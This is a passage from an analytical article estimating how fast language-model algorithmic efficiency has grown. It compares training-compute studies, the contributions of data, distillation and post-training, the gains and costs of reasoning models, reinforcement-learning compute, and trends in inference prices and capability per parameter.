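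A simpler comparison over a similar period is between GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. Anson Ho of Epoch AI describes the two as having used the same amount of training compute. The newer model scores far higher on MMLU, the older and easier exam on which MMLU-Pro builds. Non-reasoning GPT models indicate how much extra compute that improvement would once have required, which implies that algorithmic efficiency grew 2× to 5× a year, or between 32× and about 3,100× over five years. Even at equal training compute, then, the low and high estimates of the total gain differ by a factor of about 100. Since gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, its score also includes a gain from post-training.

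### Informal estimates

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was growing by about 4× a year. People inside AI companies, like him, can see training budgets that outside researchers must guess at. He thought growth had probably sped up considerably since 2020, when Hernandez and Brown, then on his team, reported about 1.7× a year. On a natural log scale, the annual rate would have risen from 0.52 to 1.39. However, Amodei's figure also includes gains from running models more efficiently on chips, which Hernandez and Brown's count of operations excludes.

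In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes disputes the 4× figure. Gains of 4× a year over the seven or so years that Amodei had worked on Transformers would multiply to 16,000×, which Byrnes does not find credible. Byrnes thinks better designs and training procedures, excluding the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, have contributed less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year.

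Byrnes suspects that companies count some gains twice. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their capacity, then buys more chips, and communication between them lowers this to 40%. Its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but an outsider would see only a larger cluster used as fully as before and count the whole increase as compute. Combining the company's efficiency figure with the outsider's compute estimate would count the engineers' work twice. Some commenters replied that Amodei may have meant 4× only as the current rate, with slower growth before. In that case, the 16,000-fold total does not follow, and the 4× figure would support the view that growth has accelerated.

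Ho's own best guess in February 2026 was 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This estimate covers all training, including post-training, and Ho stresses that it might easily change. He also says progress may have sped up in recent years as developers did more post-training. Anthropic has informally estimated the gain from post-training alone at 3× a year, without giving its reasoning.

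Some sources still use lower figures. In October 2026 Tadepalli combined four earlier estimates into a central rate of 0.92, or 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli gave half the weight to an estimate based on the price of running models and none to Scher or the capability index. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6×, but it takes this range from a 2024 study, so it adds no evidence about the years since.

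### Better training data

Every estimate in this group counts better data as a gain in efficiency. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data produced most of the recent gains. His main example is that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's Llama 2, despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. He attributes the difference almost entirely to more data and to data closer to what benchmarks test, such as mathematics, code and exam questions. He also notes that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI were each earning roughly $1 billion in revenue, mostly from AI developers as far as he could tell.

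In the same example, Millidge expects Llama 2 to know more than Qwen3 about obscure internet forum posts from 2008, because Llama 2's developers filtered web pages less. So Qwen3 might show no progress over Llama 2 on a test of predicting such posts. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also counted data improvements, but they measured them on passages from Wikipedia and an older collection of text. Adding a large set of worked mathematics problems to the training data would improve those scores only slightly, but it would greatly improve scores on a mathematics benchmark. Moving from text prediction to benchmarks can therefore raise the measured rate of progress even when developers improve their data at a steady pace.

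Millidge offered no detailed measurements but proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data. About a year later, Patel and Han ran a similar experiment for *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, with compute budgets of up to 10^19 FLOP. They measured how much compute each combination needed to reach a given average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7, equivalent to yearly gains of 1.51× and 1.24×.

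Multiplying the gains from model design and data would give 44×, but moving from the 2019 model and data to those of 2025 reduced the compute needed by only about 15×, or 1.57× a year. Patel and Han describe the two effects as mostly independent because adding them explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. However, effects that add in benchmark scores need not multiply in compute savings, and the tests were noisy. In their figures, counting data as well as model design roughly doubles the annual log growth rate, from 0.22 to 0.45.

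Even with data included, 1.57× is well below the later estimates. Patel and Han give several reasons. Their models were too small to benefit from changes that help mainly at large scale or with long passages of text, and they left out better ways of splitting text into tokens. They also used only public data sets, most of them drawn from the same web scrape, without the expert-written or synthetic data that companies now use. A different benchmark, such as one for coding, might have given very different results.

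It is also unclear whether data's large share holds at the frontier. Patel and Han think careful selection may matter most for small models, which have little capacity to spare, while large models can train on lower-quality text without much harm. Strict selection also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same text many times. If they are right, their experiment overstates what public data sets contributed to the largest models, though expensive private data may have contributed more.

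### Distillation and synthetic data

Some data improvements depend on computation that efficiency estimates usually leave out. Suppose a model took 10^25 FLOP to reach a score in 2023, and a year later a smaller model reaches it with 10^24 FLOP after training on text that a larger model wrote. Efficiency appears to have grown tenfold, but if generating the text took another 10^24 FLOP, the gain was only fivefold. If the larger model itself took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and nobody used it for anything else, there was no gain. In practice, developers use a large model for many purposes, and there is no agreed rule for how much of its training compute to count toward the smaller model.

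This practice raises later estimates more than earlier ones if synthetic data has become more common. The effect should be greatest for least-compute records, because training on a larger model's output is a direct way to make a small model unusually capable. Scher nevertheless includes such models. Anyone trying to match an existing capability can normally use existing models, so Scher counts the resulting gains as part of catch-up progress. Companies can limit these gains by restricting access to their best models.

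Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their main analysis. Including these models, which also let the team use Qwen 2.5 as a fourth family for estimating k, lowered the central rate from 6× to about 5× a year, so distillation does not seem to explain their high figure. This test is limited because developers often do not say whether they distilled a model. Even a leading model may have learned from another, as the team suspects OpenAI's o3 did from GPT-4.5. The team also could not find out how much synthetic data went into most recent models, so their main analysis probably still includes some of distillation's effect.

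Anson Ho suspects that better data explains most of the measured progress, but is not convinced that this explanation fits the estimates, because some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast growth.

### Post-training and training for benchmarks

Benchmark scores measure models after post-training, while the compute figures mostly cover pretraining. Scher thinks post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for most models in the data, so adding it would change the compute totals little. Grok 4, which used far more, is an exception. Post-training affects the estimates more through the scores, which include the gains it produces. The earlier studies of text prediction left out those gains, and including them raises the later estimates.

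Reasoning models add to the effect, because their scores depend partly on how much compute they use while answering. Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning setting. A small model that reasons at length can match a larger one that answers immediately, and the comparison then shows the fall in training compute but not the rise in running costs. Scher considers this acceptable when the question is whether someone could build a dangerous capability, since a single task usually costs little to run. The reader who criticised the analysis disagreed, because running costs still matter for most economic uses. One estimate puts the efficiency gain from early reasoning models at about 10×, which suggests that the effect is large.

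Developers may also train specifically for the tests, which can raise a model's scores more than its ability at other work and so make the measured rate too high. To check for this, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared nine benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had published results with ten on which none had, all created since 2024. Models appeared 0.12 more capable on the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

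With a k of 0.168, a capability difference of 0.12 is equivalent to doubling the training compute. If developers gained all of that difference within two years, removing it would lower the estimate from 6× to about 4× a year. The effect could be larger than this test can detect, because a company that trains on many coding and mathematics problems may improve on both groups of benchmarks, including those it has never published results for.

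The choice of benchmarks can have a similar effect even without deliberate training for a test. The index Scher used gives considerable weight to tasks in which a model acts as an agent and uses tools. Almost no developer was training for such tasks in 2023, so models from that year score poorly on them, and later models seem to gain more than they would on a test designed in 2023. Scher defends the choice on the grounds that people now want models to do these tasks. The estimate therefore measures how quickly the training compute needed for today's tasks is falling, which may be faster than methods have improved for the tasks of 2023.

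The estimates omit some kinds of progress, which lowers them. Byrnes thinks changes that let models handle much longer passages have been very important, but he could not find a figure for their effect on efficiency. Patel and Han argue that much research on model design mattered because it made larger training runs possible, by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. In an estimate based on compute, these larger runs appear as more compute, so the research is not counted as a gain in efficiency.

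## Reasoning models: a single jump or a faster rate

OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, partway through the period that the benchmark studies cover. Reasoning models score much higher than ordinary models with similar training compute, so they raise any growth estimate for a period that includes their introduction. If that gain happened only once, the higher estimates are a poor guide to growth in later years, but if reasoning training keeps getting more efficient, the faster growth may continue.

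### From GPT-4o to o1

Anson Ho and Arden Berg measured the initial gain in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They assumed that OpenAI made o1 by further training GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating benchmark scores to pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models, then found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score. Dividing this by GPT-4o's actual compute gives the compute-equivalent gain.

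The gain was about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and around 10× on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME. A similar comparison of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave estimates from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of 10×. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reason at greatest length, its gain was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. The GPT models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH, while the Claude models gained more on MATH.

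A computer can check the answers on all three benchmarks, which makes it easier to train models on similar problems. Of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had scores from matching reasoning and ordinary models, about 10% showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models did little better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Scores on most other benchmarks rose by more than five percentage points, but Ho and Berg estimated compute-equivalent gains for only three. The average gain across all kinds of tasks could therefore be well below 10×.

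Another problem would make their estimate too low. Later GPT models had better methods as well as more compute, but the curve is fitted as if compute alone raised their scores. It therefore overstates the benefit of extra compute and understates how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed. The choice of models to compare is also uncertain. OpenAI may have built o3 from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from its predecessor in more than reasoning training.

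### Post-training gains before 2024

Post-training had produced large gains before reasoning models appeared. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from techniques published between 2020 and 2023, and Epoch AI summarises the usual gain from one technique as 5× to 30×. The table gives some of Davidson and colleagues' estimates, with the one-time compute each technique required as a share of the original training compute.

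| Technique | Published | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a second model choose among 100 answers | 2021 | over 26× in mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
| Prompt the model to reason step by step | 2022 | over 9× on many benchmarks | none | 10× |
| Train on carefully cleaned scientific papers | 2022 | about 5× in science, over 67× in mathematics | 10% | 1× |
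| Train on human instructions and preferences (InstructGPT) | 2022 | over 3,900× at following instructions, none on many other tasks | 0.3% | 1× |
| Train a small model on a larger one's explanations | 2023 | about 10× on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | 1× |

Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other researchers' results and have little confidence in any single one. Developers may have chosen benchmarks that suited their techniques. The figure for step-by-step prompting comes from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training data for its size, which made extra compute look less useful and the technique more valuable. They found smaller gains with newer models. They also suspect that combining several techniques gains much less than the product of their separate gains.

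Even so, the table makes comparisons between the periods before and after 2023 less reliable, because the earlier text-prediction studies left these gains out. Suppose post-training improved benchmark performance by as much as a 10× efficiency gain would have between 2020 and 2023. A study of those three years that found 3× a year from text prediction would have found about 6.5× a year from benchmarks. Part of the apparent speed-up after 2023 would then come from counting post-training for the first time.

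### A jump in level and a change in slope

Suppose that efficiency grows steadily by 3× a year, and that one innovation adds a further 10-fold gain at a single moment. A window of T years that contains this jump has a total gain of 10 × 3^T. Its log growth rate is therefore

g = ln 3 + (ln 10)/T ≈ 1.10 + 2.30/T.

| Window containing the jump | Total gain | Log growth rate per year | Yearly factor |
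|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30× | 3.40 | 30× |
| 2 years | 90× | 2.25 | 9.5× |
| 11 years | 1.8 million× | 1.31 | 3.7× |

The underlying rate is 3× a year in every row, but the measured rate is higher over shorter windows because the jump is spread over less time. A permanent rise from 3× to 9.5× a year would also produce a measured rate of 9.5× over the two years after the change. Data from the following two years would distinguish the cases, because growth would return to 3× a year only if there had been a single jump.

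Fitting a line can exaggerate a jump further. If models are spread evenly over two years and the jump comes halfway through, a least-squares line rises by 17× a year (2.83 log units), even though the average from start to finish is 9.5× a year.

The benchmark studies of recent models cover about two and a half years. Over that period, a single 10-fold gain multiplies the yearly growth factor by about 2.5. Removing it would lower Scher's median estimate from 16× to 6.4× a year, and the capability index's main estimate from 6× to 2.4×. This correction is probably too large, because many of the models were not reasoning models and not every benchmark gained 10×. Still, one innovation could account for much of the difference between these estimates and the 3× a year found for earlier periods.

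A series of jumps can also produce a lasting change in slope. If a new 10-fold improvement arrived every two years, it would add 1.15 to the annual log growth rate for as long as the series continued. Davidson and colleagues thought some techniques, such as taking the most common of many answers, might be one-time gains. Others led to further improvements. For example, training the answer-checking model on each step of a solution gained about 8× over training it only on final answers. The effect of reasoning models on the slope therefore depends on whether comparable improvements followed o1. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is relevant here because it found both a jump and a faster trend in capability.

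### The cost of longer answers

The 10× figure covers only training compute, but reasoning models also use more compute for each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generates two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended reasoning, and extended reasoning multiplies its output by another 10 to 20 times.

Ho and Berg attribute about half of the Claude gain to reasoning training and half to longer reasoning. On a log scale, an even split of 10× gives each a factor of about 3.2. But they credit training with all the improvement that remains when extended reasoning is off, even though those answers are also longer. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, used the same Epoch AI data to compare the models at equal numbers of tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only slightly below the newer model's trend, so he attributes most of the gain to reasoning that was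 about 30 times longer. Training still mattered because it taught the model to use the extra tokens well.

How much this lowers the efficiency gain depends on how heavily people use the model. Suppose an ordinary model takes 1 unit of compute to train, and reasoning makes it as good as an ordinary model trained with 10 units. Reasoning multiplies the tokens per answer by 30. If developers increase parameters and data equally, the larger ordinary model has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so each of its tokens takes about 3.2 times as much compute. The table shows each model's total compute for training and running over its lifetime, ignoring the small amount used for reasoning training.

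| Compute to run the small ordinary model | Total for larger ordinary model | Total for reasoning model | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10× |
| 0.01 | 10.03 | 1.3 | 7.7× |
| 0.1 | 10.3 | 4 | 2.6× |
| 1 | 13.2 | 31 | 0.4× |

In this example, the reasoning model uses less compute overall only if running the small ordinary model would have taken less than about a third of its training compute. Ord notes that leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them. However, the last row overstates the compute usually needed, because many questions don't need long reasoning. For someone who wants to solve only a few hard problems, the gain remains close to 10×.

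### The cost of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from which attempts succeed. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that each update changes the model, so it must keep generating new attempts instead of reusing a fixed data set. Much of the training compute therefore goes into generating answers, unlike in ordinary pretraining.

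Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for reasoning training. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) cites an estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, about 20% of its base model's pretraining compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give 3.75% for the related DeepSeek-R1-Zero, measured in GPU-hours. The different units don't explain the gap, because R1-Zero's share would probably be even lower in FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in pretraining.

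Some reasoning models needed far less compute. The reinforcement learning for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took less than 0.01% of its pretraining compute. But the model had first been trained on reasoning generated by OpenAI's o3-mini, so its low compute use depended on an existing reasoning model.

Let r be the compute for reinforcement learning as a fraction of pretraining compute. If the resulting model matches an ordinary one with 10 times the pretraining compute, the gain after counting both stages is 10/(1 + r).

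| Reinforcement learning compute | Example | Gain after counting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | Ord's illustration for early reasoning models | 9.9× |
| 20% | The higher estimate for DeepSeek-R1 | 8.3× |
| 100% | xAI's Grok 4, according to a company chart | 5× |

This correction was small at first. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models they studied used less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives an example in which $2 million of post-training with reasoning methods lowers the necessary pretraining from $200 million to $20 million. With $2 million of post-training in both cases, the total falls from $202 million to $22 million, a 9.2-fold saving.

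These figures cover only the final training run. *Olmo 3* (2025), which gives an unusually full account of a model's costs, describes repeating post-training stages to find good settings. For one stage, the developers tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 37,000 GPU-hours in total. Including such experiments would lower the gain from reasoning if reasoning models needed more compute for them than ordinary models do.

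Efficiency can also appear to keep rising after the first jump if a study doesn't count growth in reinforcement learning compute. OpenAI used about 10 times as much of this compute for o3 as for o1. Ord estimates that a million-fold increase would improve a model by the same amount as a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute. By that estimate, a 10-fold increase is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. He also thinks GPT-5 used 10 times as much reinforcement learning compute as o3. Together, the two increases would be equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 4.6 in the 11 months between o1 and GPT-5. A study that counted only pretraining compute would record this as a gain in efficiency, even if methods had not improved.

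Such growth cannot continue for long. Once reinforcement learning takes up much of the training budget, its compute can grow only about as fast as total training compute, which Epoch AI estimates is growing roughly 4× a year. At Ord's exchange rate, that is equivalent to a gain of 1.6× a year. Measured efficiency growth could therefore fall sharply after the initial rapid expansion, even if researchers keep finding better methods as quickly as before.

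Ord's exchange rate is very uncertain. He took the slopes from a few OpenAI charts and inferred his figure for GPT-5 from its performance rather than from a published amount. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the data are limited and that reinforcement learning methods have probably improved since o1 and o3. If so, part of the improvement that Ord attributes to more compute came from greater efficiency.

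### Improvements since o1

To measure such gains directly, Khatri and colleagues compared different ways of doing reinforcement learning in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They described the share of problems that a model solves, R, as a function of reinforcement learning compute, C:

R = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B).

R0 is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling the method approaches with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply performance rises around that point.

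Some improvements raised the ceiling. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. A method with a ceiling of 52% can never solve 55% of the problems, so the compute-equivalent gain at that target is infinite. Other changes mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. With an older formula for updating the model, B was 1.77 instead of 2.01. If Cmid is the same for both, reaching 90% of the possible gain takes about 16% more compute with the older formula.

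According to Epoch AI, ScaleRL, which Khatri and colleagues assembled from existing techniques, has more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method used for DeepSeek-R1. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning became more efficient after the first reasoning models. It does not directly show a saving in operations, because Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and some of the improvement came from keeping chips busy. Better base models also help. A larger model needed only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to surpass one with 8 billion parameters, so comparing successive products would mix the effects of better reinforcement learning with those of better or larger pretraining.

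Some results from 2026 show large savings on particular tasks. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents by grading their work against detailed criteria. After 140 updates, its model matched the average score that an earlier system, DR Tulu, reached after 1,900, and it needed 6.8 times fewer attempts at the training tasks. The full training budget was about $1,700, compared with more than $30,000 for DR Tulu. This is one narrow application, and both budgets exclude the cost of pretraining the underlying model.

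Other savings are less certain. In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a method that made four attempts at each problem often matched an older one that made 16. But a separate model had to grade each reasoning step, and the comparison does not fully count the compute this used. Total compute may therefore have fallen by much less than a factor of four, or not at all.

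Even a large improvement in the efficiency of reinforcement learning has little effect on total training compute when pretraining uses most of it. If reinforcement learning takes 10% as much compute as pretraining, making it 17 times more efficient reduces the total by a factor of only 1.09. If the two stages use equal compute, the factor is 1.9. Developers can instead use the same compute to get a better model, but how much better depends on how performance rises with compute at large scale. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that fitted curves predicted mathematics scores reliably only up to about twice the compute used for the fit, and coding and planning scores less reliably.

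Models now also need fewer tokens for the same result. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, an 8.6-fold fall in eight months. Its tokens cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold, and the two models may also differ in training compute.

These results make it unlikely that progress in reasoning ended with o1, but they don't establish a yearly rate. None of them comes from training the same base model with each year's best methods and measuring the total compute needed to reach a fixed score.

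## Inference prices and model sizes as indirect measures

Outside researchers can only estimate the training compute of many recent models, but the price of running them is public. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also publish their size. Instead of training compute, researchers therefore track the lowest price at which any model reaches a given score and the size of the smallest model that reaches it. Both have fallen quickly, but better methods are only one of several reasons.

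### What moves prices and sizes

The price of having a model complete a task is roughly

tokens × operations per token × cost per operation × markup.

Each token takes about two operations for every parameter the model uses, so a smaller model with the same score is cheaper to run. Better methods can lower inference prices, but so can cheaper chips and competition. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, also lowers the price, but the cost of running the smaller model doesn't include the cost of training the larger one.

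Developers can also make a small model better by training it on more data. Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 28 trillion tokens, matches one with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion. The smaller model needs a tenth of the compute to generate each token, but twice the compute to train (1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, up from 5.9 × 10^23). Estimates based on price or model size would both show a tenfold efficiency gain, even though training became less efficient.

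The fall in running costs can also understate the gain in training efficiency. If developers increase data in proportion to parameters, training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a model one-third the size takes one-ninth of the training compute.

### Prices from April 2024 to November 2025

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026; first posted in November 2025) calculates the cost of running whole benchmarks. It multiplies each model's token price by the number of tokens the model used in Epoch AI's tests. The prices come from archived pages of the company Artificial Analysis and are always those of the cheapest provider. This method accounts for the long answers of reasoning models, which a price per token leaves out. The largest data set, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. The smallest, for the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench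 Verified, has 21 prices for 19 models.

For each benchmark they fitted the equation

ln(price) = β0 + β1 × logit(score) + β2 × t,

where t is the date in years and the logit converts a score between 0 and 1 to an unbounded scale. The price of a fixed score falls by a factor of exp(−β2) a year. The main fits include only models on the price-performance frontier, which means that no earlier model was both cheaper and better.

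The team reran the fits with only open-weight models to separate the effect of better methods from that of shrinking profits. Any company can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. The team then divided the result by the yearly improvement in hardware. The table gives 90% intervals in brackets.

| Benchmark | Models | Prices | Yearly fall in price | After removing hardware gains |
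|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Frontier, all | 53 | 5.3× (2.4–11.5×) | 3.7× (1.7–8.1×) |
| GPQA Diamond | Frontier, open-weight | 35 | 4.6× (2.2–9.6×) | 3.22× (1.54–6.75×) |
| GPQA Diamond | All open-weight | 72 | 1.2× (0.6–2.4×) | 0.85× (0.43–1.70×) |
| Mock AIME | Frontier, all | 42 | 11.7× (5.3–25.9×) | 8.2× (3.7–18.1×) |
| Mock AIME | Frontier, open-weight | 30 | 4.7× (1.9–11.3×) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9×) |
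| Mock AIME | All open-weight | 55 | 2.7× (1.4–5.2×) | 1.9× (0.96–3.6×) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Frontier, all | 13 | 4.7× (0.7–32×) | 3.3× (0.5–22.5×) |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate the overall fall in price at 5× to 10× a year and the part due to algorithms at about 3×. They define algorithms broadly, so the 3× includes better data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs.

Restricting the sample to frontier models matters more than any other step. With all open-weight models included, the price of a fixed GPQA Diamond score hardly fell, and after the hardware correction it rose slightly. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because many developers aim for speed or for abilities that these benchmarks don't test. But the restriction also steepens the trend, because a model must improve on all earlier ones to qualify, and early models have few to beat.

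The hardware correction is less important. The team divided by 1.43, assuming that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. But the Epoch AI analysis they cite reports that performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, which is a factor of 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 would raise the GPQA Diamond figure from 3.2× to 3.5×.

The intervals are probably too narrow because the team counted each new price for a model as a separate observation and assumed that its error was independent of the old one's. Even so, the interval for 3.22× runs from 0.43 to 1.91 on the log scale, which includes both the 0.52 that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers and the 0.99 from the preprint on language models.

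Converting the 3.22× to a growth rate for training efficiency widens the range further. If the saving came entirely from smaller models trained on proportionally less data, training efficiency grew by 3.22 squared, or about 10× a year. If it came entirely from training small models for longer, training efficiency may not have grown at all. Tadepalli gave this price-based estimate half the weight but warned that it comes from a small set of open models over a short period.

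Gundlach and colleagues also compare their result with a study of energy use, which found a 3.1-fold gain from better models between 2023 and 2025, or about 1.8× a year. That rate is closer to the 1.7× annual price decline they found for the weakest models on GPQA Diamond than to the 31× decline for the strongest group.

All these figures measure catch-up progress. The cost of running the best available model on each benchmark rose 3× to 18× a year over the same period, because leading models became larger or wrote longer answers.

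### Price falls before and after January 2024

*The Price of Progress* has no data from before April 2024, so it cannot show an acceleration by itself. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI covered a longer period, from November 2021 to February 2025, in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). They set milestones on six benchmarks, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, and recorded each new lowest price per token among models that matched or beat the milestone. If there were at least four such prices, they fitted a line to their logarithms.

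Epoch AI found that inference prices fell by between 9× and 900× a year, with a median of 50×. When it excluded prices from before January 2024, the median rose to 200×, which is a 35% increase in the natural log of the rate, from 3.9 to 5.3. Epoch AI gives no confidence intervals for these rates but concludes that prices had recently begun to fall faster across performance levels and benchmarks.

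The 50× median already includes prices from 2024 onwards, so the two medians do not compare separate periods. They also cover different milestones, because some have fewer than four prices left once the earlier ones are removed. Epoch AI's published price list allows a more direct comparison for the eleven milestones that had at least two record-low prices before January 2024. The table compares the fall from the first record low to the last one of 2023 with the fall from that price to the final record low in the data.

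| Benchmark | Score to match | Yearly fall to late 2023 | Yearly fall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 17× | 3.5× |
| MMLU | GPT-3.5 | 34× | 14× |
| MMLU | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.3× | 14× |
| MMLU | GPT-4 | 4.1× | 34× |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4 | 4.1× | 80× |
| MATH-500 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39× | 14× |
| MATH level 5 | GPT-4 | 9.9× | 80× |
| HumanEval (coding) | GPT-4 | 415× | 17× |
| HumanEval (coding) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39× | 5.3× |
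| Chatbot Arena (user votes) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.3× | 14× |
| Chatbot Arena (user votes) | GPT-4 | 4.1× | 370× |

Prices fell faster after 2023 for six milestones and more slowly for five. The median rate of decline rose from 10× to 14× a year. This is a 14% increase on the log scale, compared with 35% between Epoch AI's two medians.

Short time spans explain some of the difference. Without the earlier prices, every remaining trend covers less than a year, so converting it to a yearly rate magnifies the decline. For example, the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens in seven months. That 63-fold fall converts to nearly 1,200× a year, although no price in the data fell that far.

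The six accelerations are also weak evidence about methods. In all six, the earlier rate comes from one of two price drops at OpenAI. The company charged $37.50 per million tokens for GPT-4 and $15 for its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, and it lowered the price of GPT-3.5 Turbo from $2 to $0.75. The trends draw on 36 different prices. Nine of the 11 from before 2024 are OpenAI's, compared with only three of the 25 later ones. The other 22 come from companies such as Google, Meta, Anthropic, Mistral and Microsoft, whose cheap models gave customers alternatives that had barely existed in 2023.

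More model releases lower record prices, just as they lower compute records, and more sellers put pressure on profits. Epoch AI found no clear evidence that lower profit margins caused prices to fall, but it did not model the causes. It also notes that training aimed at benchmarks seems to have become more common since 2024.

The later median may also be higher because it includes new milestones. A record score set in 2024 enters only the later data, and the price of reaching a high score tends to fall faster than the price of reaching a low one, as Gundlach and colleagues also found.

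Differences in token use turn out to be a lesser problem for Epoch AI's method. Newer models might cost less per token but use more tokens, so that the cost of a finished task falls more slowly than the price per token. Cottier's team excluded reasoning models for this reason and checked six trends against the full cost of running the benchmark. In the largest discrepancy, the price per token fell by a factor of 400 a year and the full cost by a factor of 200.

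The later study suggests, if anything, that the decline in prices may have slowed. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 5× to 10× a year from April 2024 to November 2025, which includes most of the months in which Epoch AI found 200×. They attribute the gap partly to counting all the tokens and having many more models per benchmark. They also suggest that prices may have fallen unusually fast in the market's first years, before their data begin.

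Two publications from 2026 give different rates of decline in inference prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that prices from 2020 to 2026 halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, which is a fall of 1.9× and 1.6× a year. Du groups models by their place in the market, and the models in each tier improve over time, so the price of a fixed capability falls faster than these rates. Epoch AI's commentary on inference costs puts that fall at 5× to 10× a year, but notes that benchmarks may exaggerate it because distilled models do disproportionately well on them and seem more brittle in other work.

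### Capability per parameter

A model's parameter count does not depend on chip prices or profit margins. Xiao and colleagues (2024) used it in *Densing Law of LLMs* to define a model's capability density. They trained a series of reference models and worked out how benchmark performance rises with size. If a 4-billion-parameter model performs as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model would, its density is 3.

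The main analysis covers 29 open-weight models released since Meta's first LLaMA in February 2023, tested before any post-training. The team fitted a line to the logarithm of the highest density reached at each date:

ln(ρmax) = A × t + B,

where t is in days. The slope A was 0.0073, which means that maximum density doubles every 95 days and grows 14× a year. The fit explains 91% of the variation in these maximum values.

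In a separate comparison based on MMLU scores, the team traced the trend back to GPT-3 in 2020 and split it at ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Period | Slope per day | Doubling time (days) | Log growth rate per year | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to ChatGPT | 0.0048 | 144 | 1.75 | 5.8× |
| After ChatGPT | 0.0073 | 95 | 2.67 | 14× |

Xiao and colleagues report that growth was 50% faster after ChatGPT's release. They used the same benchmark and definition for both periods, which avoids some of the problems of comparing separate studies. However, they don't report confidence intervals for the two growth rates or the number of models used to estimate each, so the published figures don't show whether the difference is statistically significant.

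The earlier slope is probably less reliable than the later one. Xiao and colleagues left older models out of their main analysis because most open ones could not achieve meaningful scores on the benchmarks. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Near the bottom of an S-shaped curve, a small change in score corresponds to a large change in effective size. Over the 30 months from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, the two slopes give total gains that differ by a factor of about ten, so a tenfold error in the density of the first or last model could remove the whole difference.

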